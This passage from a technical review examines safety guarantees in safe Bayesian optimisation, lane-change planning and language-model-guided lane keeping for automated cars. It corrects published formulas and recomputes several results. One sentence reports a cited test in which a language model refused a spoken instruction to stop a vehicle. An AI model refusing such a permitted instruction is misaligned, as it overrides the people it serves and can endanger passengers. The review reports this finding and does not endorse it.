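where $\gamma$ measures how much $t$ trials can reveal about the function. Even with $B = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and a risk tolerance of 1%, the multiple at the tenth trial is about 314. A rule this strict would admit almost nothing.

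Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that implementations use a fixed multiple such as 2, 3 or 4. This may work well, but the proof no longer applies. Newer formulas give much smaller multiples that are still valid, and they built one into a version called Real-β-SafeOpt. But this version still needs $B$, and they know of no way to derive a numerical value for $B$ from what an engineer realistically knows about a machine.

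They tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions with a true norm of 10, running each algorithm 10,000 times per function. The last column gives the final setting's quality as a percentage of the best possible.

| Algorithm | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, on the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiple of 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
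| Valid formula, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, correct bound (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

A developer who guesses too low a bound on this norm loses safety, which is a warning for anyone who adopts Cosner and colleagues' rule, with its multiple of only 0.5. If the guess is too high, the search may never leave its starting point, which supports their complaint about excess caution. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

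LoSBO, in the last row, is Fiedler and colleagues' main remedy. It still uses the statistical model to decide which safe setting to try next, but not to decide which settings are safe. For that it uses only the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. If a trial produced the safety measurement $y$, a new setting at distance $d$ is safe as long as

$$y - E - L\,d \geq \text{threshold}$$

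The true value is at least $y - E$ at the old setting and can fall by at most $L\,d$ between the old setting and the new one, so it is at least $y - E - L\,d$ at the new setting. If the limits $E$ and $L$ are correct, this guarantee always holds, not just with high probability.

The remaining difficulty is finding $L$. In the tests, the researchers calculated it from the artificial functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real machine. Engineers can't safely measure it through trials either, because they need $L$ to know which trials are safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm. That paper and an earlier one, *PACSBO* (2024), keep the norm but estimate it from the data during the search, and the 2025 paper proves that its version is safe with high probability. However, $L$ is something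 an engineer can interpret, and a test driver can dispute a claim such as "a 10% change in this gain moves the car by at most 40 centimetres".

### Tests on a car

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits at once and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra. The car drove laps of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h, and the software changed the controller's parameters between laps. Under the two safety limits, the car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned line, and it could not turn faster than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second after the software simulated a 1-metre push to the side. The second limit rules out controllers that follow bends closely but swerve back and forth on a straight.

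In the first experiment, with one parameter scaled from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant for the first limit was 4 metres. Suppose the car strays by at most 0.6 metres on a lap, and the measurement is accurate to 0.1 metres. The margin is then at least 1.3 metres, so the software may move the parameter by up to 1.3/4, or about a third of its range, without breaking this limit.

After 15 laps, the tracking score was 70% better than at the start. In a second experiment with three parameters, the score after 13 laps was 28% better than at the start of that experiment. The car never broke either limit.

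These results are encouraging, but the guarantee depended on constants that came from expert knowledge and simulation. For the turning limit, the team used a constant of 3 in the simulations and 1.5 on the car, and the smaller value allows steps twice as large. A communication fault also fed false measurements into the search. If any of them was wrong by more than the assumed error limit, the proof did not cover the settings the software derived from it. In 100 simulated runs of each task, a SafeOpt-type algorithm without a valid norm bound had no violations either, so the tests don't show that the stronger guarantee prevented any.

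This experiment did not use anyone's preferences, since the software minimised tracking error. Theiner and colleagues do use a passenger's preferences, but without a guarantee that every style tried is acceptable. A personalised car would need both the preferences and the guarantee. The algorithm used on the Opel already keeps the quantity to improve separate from the safety limits, so in principle a passenger's comparisons could replace the tracking score while sensors continue to measure safety.

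### When the user decides what was safe

Cosner and colleagues describe comparisons as feedback on performance and labels as feedback on safety, but they use both to estimate the same utility. If the user prefers a fast setting to one they have labelled safe, the software raises its estimate for the fast setting and for untried settings close to it. Some of those untried settings may then pass the safety rule because the user liked a similar one. Cosner and colleagues also assume that people always rank unsafe behaviour below safe behaviour, but some drivers would rather roll past a stop sign than halt.

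Learning a user's preferences can also push a car steadily towards a limit. Mo and colleagues simulated a passenger, "Alice", who values speed. When she was simulated as least prone to motion sickness, learning raised the car's mean speed from 17.3 to 18.8 m/s and her mean sickness score from 0.24 to 0.39. Their weighted sum has no fixed limit to stop this trend.

A label also depends on what the user notices. In the laboratory, a motion-capture system recorded the true positions of the robot and the obstacles, but the algorithm learned from the user's impression. A passenger can't see how much grip the tyres have left or how close a cyclist came in the blind spot. Each label also covers only one drive. If a setting causes a near miss on one drive in 20, a single trial will show no problem 95% of the time.

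Labels are also less consistent than comparisons. Li and colleagues expected this in their exoskeleton study, because a comparison involves only the last two gaits, while labelling consistently requires the user to remember all the earlier ones. Their lowest category covered gaits that felt "unsafe or uncomfortable", which is sensible for an exoskeleton, but a car's designer needs to separate safety from comfort. A hard stop for a child in the road is safe but uncomfortable, and a smooth, comfortable ride is unsafe if the car is half a second behind a lorry.

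A formal guarantee does not remove this problem. SafeOpt works with any score. In one test, the score was a person's rating of films, "unsafe" meant a below-average rating, and the algorithm very rarely recommended an unsafe film. If the score is a passenger's opinion of the driving, the theorem bounds the probability that the passenger will rate the driving badly.

LoSBO can't use safe/unsafe labels that are sometimes wrong. If "safe" counts as 1, "unsafe" as 0 and the threshold is 0.5, one wrong label is an error of 1, so the error limit $E$ has to be at least 1. Even a "safe" label then gives a lower bound of at most 1 − 1 − $L\,d$, which is never above zero, so no new setting can reach the threshold. SafeOpt could treat the labels as noisy evidence of the probability that the user says "safe", but it would need many labels to estimate that probability.

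*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns from human preferences and, with high probability, keeps every policy it tries during training within its constraints. They tested it on an artificial problem and a language model, not on vehicles. Such a guarantee might take many human answers. In their bound, halving the permitted error in the final result multiplies the number of answers by between 128 and 256. By comparison, Cosner and colleagues' user judged 120 trials in total.

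Users can more reliably judge how an intervention feels. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) describes a system in which a person steers a robot with a device that pushes back when a barrier function detects danger. The person replays a run and edits the force at a few moments, and the software adjusts the controller's response to match. In simulation, this brought the forces closer to what the person wanted, but a comprehensive user study is still to come. The adjusted parameters also affect how early the controller reacts, so such a system still needs a separate limit on how weak the response may become.

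Measuring safety with sensors avoids the problems with labels, but it's much easier on an empty test track than in traffic. The same setting gives nearly the same result on every lap of the track, whereas in traffic the smallest gap to another vehicle depends mostly on what the other driver does. If that gap varies by 20 metres from day to day at the same setting, LoSBO has to treat the variation as measurement error, and $E$ becomes so large that the software can't certify any new setting.

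## Adapting to other drivers during a lane change

The gap to the next car depends partly on that car's driver, whose habits software can also try to learn. *Safe Interactive Motion Planning by Differentiable Optimal Control and Online Preference Learning* (Chavez Armijos, Berntorp and Di Cairano, 2025) presents a planner from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories that learns the preferences of surrounding drivers during a lane change, not those of the person in the car. This matters for personalisation because the style a user picks has to work among those drivers. For example, a user who likes to merge into small gaps may need the driver behind to brake, which some drivers won't do.

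*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) found that, in simulated freeway lane changes, a planner that assumed everyone drives alike performed significantly worse than one that knew every driver's intentions and aggressiveness.

### The safety ellipse

The Mitsubishi planner draws an ellipse around each car that other cars must stay out of. If $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between two cars along and across the road, and $\Delta v$ is their difference in speed, the rule is

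$$\Psi = \frac{\Delta x^2}{r^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{b^2} - 1 \geq 0 \quad \text{with } r = a + \frac{\Delta v^2}{d_{\max}}$$

In the simulations, $a$ was 1 metre, $b$ was 3 metres and $d_{\max}$, the maximum deceleration, was 5 m/s². The ellipse therefore extends 3 metres to each side. It extends 6 metres lengthwise if the speeds differ by 5 m/s, but only 1 metre if they are equal.

A distance of one metre is too short, because the formula measures between single points on cars with a wheelbase of 5 metres. If two such cars were in the same lane at the same speed, with these points 3 metres apart, they would overlap, but $\Psi$ would be 8. The specification can therefore hold during a collision if the published numbers are used.

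### The learned parameter

A control barrier function limits how fast $\Psi$ may fall. In its simplest form, the planner's condition is

$$\dot\Psi \geq -\theta\,\Psi$$

The number $\theta$ plays the role of $\kappa$ in the car-following example, but here the software learns it for each nearby driver. (The full version adds terms in $\Psi^3$ and higher odd powers.) Suppose two cars are side by side, 4 metres apart, so that $\Psi$ is 0.78. With $\theta = 0.5$ they may approach each other at up to 0.44 m/s, and with $\theta = 2$ at up to 1.75 m/s. Chavez Armijos and colleagues describe a larger value as more cautious, but under their formula it allows a faster approach and is therefore less cautious.

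Both cars affect $\dot\Psi$, so the planner solves one optimisation problem for all the cars together. The solution contains the autonomous car's steering and acceleration and the predicted reactions of the other drivers. A merge can therefore meet the condition in the planner's calculation because the planner assumes that the driver behind will brake.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate from noisy measurements, adjusts $\theta$ as the other cars move. At each step the software predicts their movements, observes what they do, and corrects $\theta$ by the prediction error times a gain $K$. With one parameter and one measurement, the gain is

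$$K = \frac{P H}{H^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the variance of the estimate, $R$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $H$ is how far the predicted position shifts when $\theta$ changes by one unit. In an invented example with $P = 0.1$, $R = 0.1$ and $H = 2$ metres, the gain is 0.4. If the other car is half a metre from its predicted position, the estimate of $\theta$ changes by 0.2, and its variance drops from 0.1 to 0.02.

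The researchers tested one version that adjusts the parameters directly and another that uses a small neural network to compute them from the traffic situation.

### A 25% allowance

Because the estimate of $\theta$ is uncertain, the planner adds a margin. It treats the error as Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, and requires the barrier condition to hold with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\theta\Psi$, this becomes

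$$\dot\Psi \geq -\theta\,\Psi + z\,\sigma$$

The study set $\varepsilon$ at 0.25, which makes $z$ about 0.67. With $\theta = 1$, $\Psi = 0.78$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, $\Psi$ may then fall by 0.64 per second instead of 0.78.

The minus sign in front of the margin in the paper is probably a misprint. It would allow a fall of 0.91 per second, at which the condition has only a 25% chance of holding, but the margin made the simulated car more cautious.

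The 25% covers only the uncertainty about the learned parameters. Errors in the sensors, the vehicle model or the predicted paths come on top.

### The simulated lane change

The car had to move into a gap between two cars in the next lane. The table compares the adaptive planners with two that did not learn. Speed disruption is the sum of the squared differences between the following car's speed and the speed its driver wanted.

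| Planner | Time | Speed disruption, following car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no margin | 5.95 s | 1,058 | Changed lanes but broke the safety constraint |
| Fixed, with margin | 19.95 s | 509 | Never changed lanes |
| Adaptive, direct | 14.5 s | 923 | Changed lanes |
| Adaptive, neural network | 16.3 s | 821 | Changed lanes |

Without a margin, the fixed planner forced the following car to brake abruptly. With a margin, the fixed planner stayed in its lane, so its time of 19.95 seconds is presumably the length of the simulation. The adaptive planners changed lanes and disturbed the following car 13% and 22% less than the fixed planner without a margin, but took more than twice as long.

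This is a single scenario, and the published starting positions put two of the other cars in the same place. The fixed planner with a margin may also be an unusually weak baseline. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Börve, Murgovski and Laine, 2025) simulated lane changes by an articulated lorry in dense traffic. The robust planner, which guards against every decision in its model of the other driver, still succeeded in 69 of 100 runs. Planners that allowed a small risk succeeded in 71 to 81, depending on how they handled that risk, and none of them collided.

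The Mitsubishi planner is also still too slow for a real car. One update of the driver estimates took 0.28 to 0.35 seconds on a desktop processor, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds. The simulation can be paused until the update finishes, but a real car at 30 m/s travels 8 to 10 metres during one update.

### What the planner assumes about other drivers

The planner needs a separate predictor that forecasts what each driver would do if drivers didn't react to one another. If this predictor misses that a driver plans to turn off the road, the filter may wrongly classify the driver's slowing down as willingness to yield.

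Chavez Armijos and colleagues also assume that every driver is rational and safe, and so avoids situations in which a collision has become unavoidable. This leaves out a driver who is looking at a phone. Even an attentive driver may refuse to make room. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers signal their intentions in lane changes, notes that people may exploit an automated car's caution and bully it. A driver who closes the gap because they expect the automated car to back off is still acting rationally.

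Ignoring other drivers' reactions can also lead to a crash. Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change*, simulated a car at 10 m/s with an obstacle 6 metres ahead and another car just behind it in the next lane. A planner that treated the other car as holding its speed found no permissible manoeuvre, and its car hit the obstacle. Planners that accounted for the other car's reaction changed lanes safely, even though the simulated driver was less cooperative than their main model assumed.

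Quan and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with a hard limit on how far the other car's acceleration may differ from the model's prediction, set at 0.5 m/s² in their simulation. If the model predicts braking at 2 m/s² and the driver accelerates at 1 m/s² instead, the error is six times the limit. Their safety theorem also applies only once the software has detected that the other car is braking, so it doesn't cover the start of the lane change, before the other driver has responded.

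A car can also learn the range of a driver's possible actions. Researchers tested this approach in physical experiments in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Their planner widens the range whenever it observes an action outside it, but the car still will not have planned for the first such action.

Börve and colleagues state that their probabilistic guarantees no longer hold once the model of the other driver is learned. The Mitsubishi planner has the same problem, because its 25% figure is correct only if the filter estimates its own uncertainty correctly.

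### From one step to a whole trip

The 25% bound applies to a single step of 0.05 seconds. Over several steps, the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step (a union bound). The bound is therefore 50% for two steps and 100% for four steps, or 0.2 seconds, at which point it no longer rules anything out. The faster adaptive lane change took 290 steps. The sum over those steps, 72.5, is not a probability, but it means that the condition fails on at most 72.5 of them on average.

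The probability of at least one failure depends on how failures at different steps are correlated. If the planner used its full failure allowance at every step and the failures were independent, at least one failure in 290 steps would be practically certain. But a driver's temperament hardly changes in 15 seconds, so a planner that misjudges someone at one step will probably misjudge them at the next. In the extreme case, it is wrong about one driver in four for the whole manoeuvre and always right about the others, so the probability of at least one failure is 25%.

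Börve and colleagues' simulations of an unregulated crossing show this clustering. The other driver could brake or drive on, and the planner looked seven steps ahead with an allowance of 5%. When the allowance applied to each step separately, the union bound was 35%, but only 4.9% of 10,000 runs broke the distance rule, and those runs broke it more than three times each on average. When the allowance covered all seven steps together, the share of runs that broke it fell to 1.7%, and the lorry still crossed first almost as often (47.6% of runs, down from 50.0%).

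A designer can also set an acceptable risk for the whole manoeuvre and work out how much risk to allow at each step. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove that if each step is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, then $H$ steps are all safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. This result requires a new, independent disturbance at each step, so it does not cover a driver's temperament, which persists from one step to the next. The union bound, which limits the total risk to the sum of the risks at each step, does not require independence. For a 1% risk over 290 steps, both methods allow a risk of about 1 in 29,000 per step.

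The margin must then grow from 0.67 to about 4 standard deviations. In the earlier example it would be 0.80, more than the 0.78 that $\theta\Psi$ allows, so the cars could not move any closer until the software could predict the other driver more precisely. Calculating such a small risk also depends on the far tail of the Gaussian, where it is least trustworthy as a model of human behaviour.

These bounds can be very loose. In one of Mestres and colleagues' examples, 20 steps with $\delta = 0.1$ guarantee only a 12% probability of staying safe, but the simulated robot left the safe set far less often than the 88% the bound allows. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) avoid adding up small risks by constraining the probability of staying safe over the whole period. The software then has to estimate that probability.

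### A broken condition is not a crash

The barrier condition limits how quickly the car approaches the boundary of the safe set, so a car can break the condition without colliding. Even an exact probability for the whole trip would therefore not be a collision probability. For the two level cars with $\theta = 0.5$, the permitted approach speed is 0.44 m/s. If they approach at 0.5 m/s for one step, they break the condition but end up only 2.5 centimetres closer, still almost 4 metres apart. They would leave the safe set only if they came within 3 metres, where two ordinary cars would still have about a metre of space between them.

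*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (Liao and Yang, 2026) makes the same distinction for a controller that keeps heavy vehicles from skidding. The controller allows a risk of about 2% per 0.05-second step, so the union bound passes 100% after about 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. Yet the vehicle never left the safe set in their simulations. Liao and Yang explain that this is because the barrier value can't jump suddenly and the condition leaves room to recover while the vehicle is well inside the set.

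The Mitsubishi planner's ellipse can be shorter than a car, so a low probability of breaking the condition does not ensure a low probability of a crash.

### Why cautious driving teaches the car little

Chavez Armijos and colleagues remark that the filter can learn a driver's preferences only if the traffic situation brings them out, and that cautious initial settings can prevent this. If the car keeps its distance, the other driver has no reason to react, so the predicted movement is almost the same for every $\theta$ and $H$ is small. The formula for the gain shows that the car then learns little, and that it learns nothing if $H$ is zero. With $H = 0.1$ instead of 2, the same half-metre error changes $\theta$ by only 0.05, and the variance stays at 0.099. The margin therefore stays wide, which keeps the car at a distance.

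The user's preferences could also affect how much the car learns about the drivers around it. A car set to an assertive style would learn more than one set to a defensive style, because it would make other people brake.

Some researchers let the car probe other drivers, for example by edging towards the next lane to see whether the driver there slows down. This worked better than passive observation in the simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023). But Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, point out that probing often doesn't help the car reach its own goal, so the car also has to recognise when probing is appropriate.

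Probing is also risky when there is little room. In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a car that tested whether people would yield made better progress with almost no near-misses, as long as it started slowly or at a safe distance. When it started close to the other car and at high speed, probing could cause near-misses. A version that learned when not to probe had significantly fewer near-misses because it let the other driver go first in those situations, but it then could not find out whether that driver would have yielded.

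## Adapting lane keeping to instructions in plain language

The 2021 method from Wang and colleagues constrains the probability of staying safe over a longer period, whereas the lane-change planner limits risk one step at a time. Two of these researchers later helped build a personalised system on this idea. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) simulate a car that keeps its lane on roads with unknown grip while its user gives instructions such as "Reduce the cornering speed".

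### Two loops

The outer loop runs between drives. A language model reads the user's instruction and picks four numbers, each from a short list.

| Setting | Allowed values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $e_{\max}$ | 3, 5 or 10 metres | How far the car may stray from the centre line |
| $\mu_0$ | 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 | First guess at the road's friction (icy, medium or dry) |
| $\sigma_0$ | 0.05 or 0.3 | Uncertainty of that guess |
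| $\bar\sigma$ | 0.05 or 0.3 | Assumed error of the friction measurements |

The first number defines the safe set, and the other three configure the software that estimates friction. After each drive, the language model receives the user's feedback and data about the drive, and may choose new values.

The inner loop uses these numbers to restrict steering and acceleration several times a second. It doesn't wait for the language model, so a slow answer can't delay a steering command. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source system in which a language model turns spoken commands directly into vehicle commands. Some models took many seconds to answer, and one refused an instruction to stop.

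The paper's abstract describes risk tolerance as varying between users. However, the language model is never prompted to set the risk tolerance $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 in every experiment for which the paper gives a value.

### The long-term safety probability

The inner loop is built around a number $\Psi$, the probability that the car stays in the safe set from now until a few seconds ahead. The software can estimate it by simulation:

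1. It draws a friction value from its current belief about the road.
2. It simulates the next few seconds with an ordinary controller at the wheel.
3. It records whether the car stayed within $e_{\max}$ of the centre line throughout.
4. It repeats this many times. The share of successful simulations is the estimate of $\Psi$.

In one experiment, the software simulated 100 futures of 7.5 seconds each. With that many simulations, an estimate of 0.90 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. The software can also use values of $\Psi$ computed in advance, so it has less to compute while driving.

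The software then allows only those controls that meet this condition:

$$\frac{E[\Psi_{\text{next}}] - \Psi}{\Delta t} \;\geq\; -\gamma\,\big(\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $E[\Psi_{\text{next}}]$ is the expected safety probability one step later, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. (The general version allows certain other increasing functions.) This is the control barrier condition with $\Psi - (1-\varepsilon)$ in place of the distance function $h$, so it keeps the safety probability above the threshold $1-\varepsilon$.

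With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, a car with a safety probability of 0.96 may choose a control that lowers this probability to 0.954 on average. At 0.90 the car must not choose a control that lowers the probability, and at 0.85 it must choose one that raises the probability to at least 0.855.

An ordinary control barrier function also depends on how an engineer writes $h$, because the shape of $h$ determines how early the car has to react. $\Psi$ depends only on which states count as safe, so Wang, Deng and their co-authors are comfortable letting a language model define the safe set without also having to get the shape of a function right.

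### The theorem

If $\Psi$ starts above $1-\varepsilon$ and the car meets the condition at every step, then the expected value of $\Psi$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every later step.

The proof is short if $\gamma$ is a constant. Let $q$ be the amount by which the average of $\Psi$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. Averaging both sides of the condition over all possible rides gives

$$q_{\text{next}} \;\geq\; (1 - \gamma\,\Delta t)\,q$$

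Since $q$ starts positive and $\gamma\,\Delta t$ is less than 1, $q$ can shrink at every step but never becomes negative. With the values above, it keeps at least 90% of its value at each step. An average of 0.96 can therefore fall to about 0.92 within a second and then further towards 0.90. The paper's conclusion describes the safety probability as non-decreasing, but the condition ensures this only at or below the threshold.

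The theorem also uses the ordinary controller to define $\Psi$, although the restricted controller drives the car. It therefore doesn't directly give the probability that the car, as actually driven, stays in the safe set for the next 7.5 seconds. It does imply that the car is in the safe set at any given moment with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, because the period in $\Psi$ includes the present, so $\Psi$ is zero whenever the car is outside the set. As in the lane change, a bound for each moment is weaker than a bound for the whole trip.

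### Good rides can make up for bad ones

An average safety probability of 0.95 can mean 0.99 on nine rides out of ten and 0.59 on the tenth. At the 0.90 threshold used in the experiments, the probability on the tenth ride could be as low as 0.09.

The average is still useful to someone about to set off, because they don't know which ride they will get. It also limits how common bad rides can be, since at any given moment at most one ride in five can have a safety probability of 0.5 or less. But partway through the tenth ride, the software may have calculated that the car is in serious trouble, and the theorem would still hold because the other nine rides keep the average high enough.

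The one-step condition protects this unlucky passenger more than the theorem does, because it applies on every ride. If $\Psi$ has dropped to 0.59, the car has to choose a control that raises $\Psi$ to at least 0.621 on average. If the car can keep doing so, the expected value is back to about 0.79 after a second.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) set out the underlying theory in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*. They criticise a rival method that limits the average of the barrier function, because limiting an average does little to control the spread around it. Their own method uses the average of a probability instead. This is an improvement, since the average of a probability is itself a probability, but neither method controls the spread between rides.

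### What the car believes about the road

The software calculates $\Psi$ from its belief about friction. If it assigns a high probability to the road being dry when the road is icy, it simulates futures on a dry road, finds that nearly all of them go well, and meets the condition at a speed too high for ice.

How soon it discovers the mistake depends on the settings from the language model. The estimator combines its current guess $\mu$, which has uncertainty $\sigma$, with a new measurement $M$:

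$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\bar\sigma^2\,\mu + \sigma^2 M}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the first guess of the friction is 0.9 and the true value is 0.35. With an uncertain guess ($\sigma_0 = 0.3$) and trusted measurements ($\bar\sigma = 0.05$), a single accurate measurement brings the estimate down to 0.36. With a confident guess ($\sigma_0 = 0.05$) and distrusted measurements ($\bar\sigma = 0.3$), the same measurement brings it down only to 0.89, and it takes 36 measurements to get halfway to the true value. At one measurement every 0.2 seconds, that is about 7 seconds, or almost 60 metres at 8 m/s.

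The language model is allowed to pick the second combination. Its instructions are to lower its trust in the measurements if the estimator may be unreliable, and after the first drive the prompts include fog and rain as example reasons. A user who firmly says the road is dry and adds that it's foggy could well get these settings.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when a user wrongly believes an icy road is dry. They used five language models and repeated the wrong information before a second drive. "Time within 3 metres" is the share of time the car spent less than 3 metres from the centre line. The ranges cover the five models.

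| | First drive | Second drive |
|---|---|---|
| Initial friction guess | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| Estimate after measurements | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.35 to 0.36 |
| Time within 3 metres | 94% to 100% | 100% |

The estimator did most of the correcting during the first drive, and the language model only improved the starting guess for the second. With DeepSeek-Chat, that guess moved only from 0.90 to 0.84, but the car still reached the right estimate and stayed within 3 metres.

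In all the published example instructions for this test, the user is wrong but expresses doubt, as in "I think the road is dry, though there's some doubt". Under the prompt, the language model should respond to doubt with a larger $\sigma_0$, which makes the correction fast. A user who is wrong and confident would therefore be a harder test. The researchers included confident wrong guesses in a separate comparison of controllers, but they report those results only together with many others.

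The simulations also keep friction constant during each drive. The estimator assumes this too, so its uncertainty shrinks with every measurement. If a car has collected 100 accurate measurements on a dry road with a friction of 0.8 and then reaches a stretch of ice, it needs another 100 measurements before the estimate is halfway to the new value. That takes 20 seconds, or 160 metres at 8 m/s, even though nobody has given the car any wrong information. As with changing preferences, discounting old measurements would speed this up but make the estimate noisier.

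A controller with formal safety limits can still fail if it assumes the wrong road conditions. In *VLM-CASE*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a car following another that brakes hard, using a controller whose safety limits depend on friction. When the controller assumed dry grip on a snowy road, it succeeded in only half of its 18 runs, because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and left the lane. When it received information about the snow from a model that interprets camera images, it succeeded in all 18.

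A camera can detect snow before the car reaches it, while tyre-based estimators can only assess the surface the car is already on. But the image model can misidentify the surface. It was correct in 84% of test images before the researchers trained it for the task and in 99% afterwards. The training and test images came from the same simulator, with artificial snow added to the road, so these figures may not hold on real winter roads.

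The estimator's first guess can also be too pessimistic. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues started it at 0.3, which is right for ice. A controller that never updated this guess kept the car in its lane on icy, wet and dry roads but drove slowly on all of them. The adaptive controller also kept the car in its lane, and it drove faster where the grip allowed. So when the first guess is pessimistic, learning about the road mainly lets the car drive faster, and the safety risk comes from optimistic guesses.

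### When no control meets the condition

The theorem assumes that the car can meet the condition at every step, but doesn't prove that a suitable control exists. The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues gives a simple example of how this assumption can fail. A system is safe as long as its position is at least 1, but its controls stop working at 1.5, and from there it drifts into the unsafe region. Three rival methods, which considered only the immediate future, all had a final safety probability of zero. The new method accounted for the later loss of control and kept the average at about 0.8, still below the 0.9 that the listed risk tolerance of 0.1 requires. Random disturbances presumably pushed the system to 1.5 now and then, where no control can meet the condition.

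Learning that the road is more dangerous than believed can have a similar effect, because the one-step condition covers changes in belief as well as movements of the car. Suppose $\Psi$ is 0.95, and a measurement then suggests ice, so that $\Psi$ for the same position and speed drops to 0.60. The condition requires an expected value of at least 0.945 a tenth of a second later. No steering or braking command can raise $\Psi$ that much so quickly. The assumption is therefore most likely to fail when a new measurement shows that the earlier belief was too optimistic. The published algorithm has no fallback for such a step.

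The starting condition can also fail. The researchers tested all 36 combinations of the language model's four settings on icy, wet and dry roads, for 108 cases in total. In 71 of them, none of the three controllers they compared reached a safety probability of 0.3. They classed these cases as infeasible because the car's initial state was not safe enough for the requirements. The theorem's guarantee does not cover these cases, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

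This classification came after the simulations. Before a real drive, the software could calculate $\Psi$ and, if the value was too low, block the drive or request other settings. The published procedure instead passes the language model's choice straight to the controller.

### Results on icy roads

The new controller was compared with two others that also plan ahead and adapt to friction. One is an adaptive predictive controller with a detailed tyre model, and the other adds limits that keep the car from skidding. On icy roads, both failed to keep the lane when planning 2 seconds ahead but succeeded when planning 4 seconds ahead. The new controller kept the safety probability above 0.9 with every planning length tested, because $\Psi$ already accounts for the more distant future. In the 37 feasible cases, it was also much safer than the others at similar speeds.

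In the personalisation test, the user asked for an aggressive ride and then, before the next drive, for a conservative one. All three controllers got their settings from the same five language models, and the table gives the range across those models. The speeds are presumably in metres per second.

| Controller | Instruction | Mean distance from centre line | Mean speed | Time within 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
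| New | Aggressive | 0.78 to 1.03 m | 8.2 to 8.6 | 96% to 100% |
| New | Conservative | 0.39 to 0.55 m | 6.9 to 7.9 | 96% to 100% |
| Predictive | Aggressive | 1.75 to 2.16 m | 7.9 to 8.2 | 39% to 50% |
| Predictive | Conservative | 1.72 to 2.09 m | 8.0 to 8.6 | 54% to 60% |
| With skid limits | Aggressive | 1.62 to 2.12 m | 8.2 to 9.9 | 48% to 68% |
| With skid limits | Conservative | 1.52 to 1.67 m | 8.3 to 9.0 | 61% to 72% |

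With the new controller, the conservative instruction made the car slower and brought it closer to the centre line for every language model. But it did not always make the car safer by the study's measure, the time within 3 metres, which fell from 99% to 96% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

That measure is a share of time, not of successful trips, so a score of 96% could mean that every drive went wrong for a moment or that one drive in 25 went wrong from start to finish. One baseline result is also inconsistent. With settings from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the predictive controller spent 61% of the time at least 3 metres from the centre line, so its mean distance should be at least 1.83 metres, but the published figure is 1.75. The two columns probably cover different parts of the drives. The discrepancy is far too small to explain the gap between the controllers.

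In a separate demonstration, a user gave three instructions in a row. The first produced a slow, smooth ride and the second a more aggressive one. The third was unrelated to driving style, so the language model relied on the earlier instructions and driving data, and the ride was smooth but efficient. This is sensible behaviour, but one demonstration can't show how reliably a model recognises an irrelevant remark.

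No passenger took part in any of these drives. The car's driving changed as expected in response to the instructions, but the results don't show whether the people who asked for a calmer ride would have been satisfied.

### Letting an instruction redraw the safe set

The prompt tells the language model to choose a larger $e_{\max}$ for users who want more aggressive driving. The user's preference therefore changes what counts as "safe", and even the strictest option is loose. The simulated car is 1.55 metres wide, so in a 3.5-metre lane it touches the line when it is about 1 metre off centre. At 3 metres it is entirely in the next lane, and at 10 metres it is almost three lanes away.

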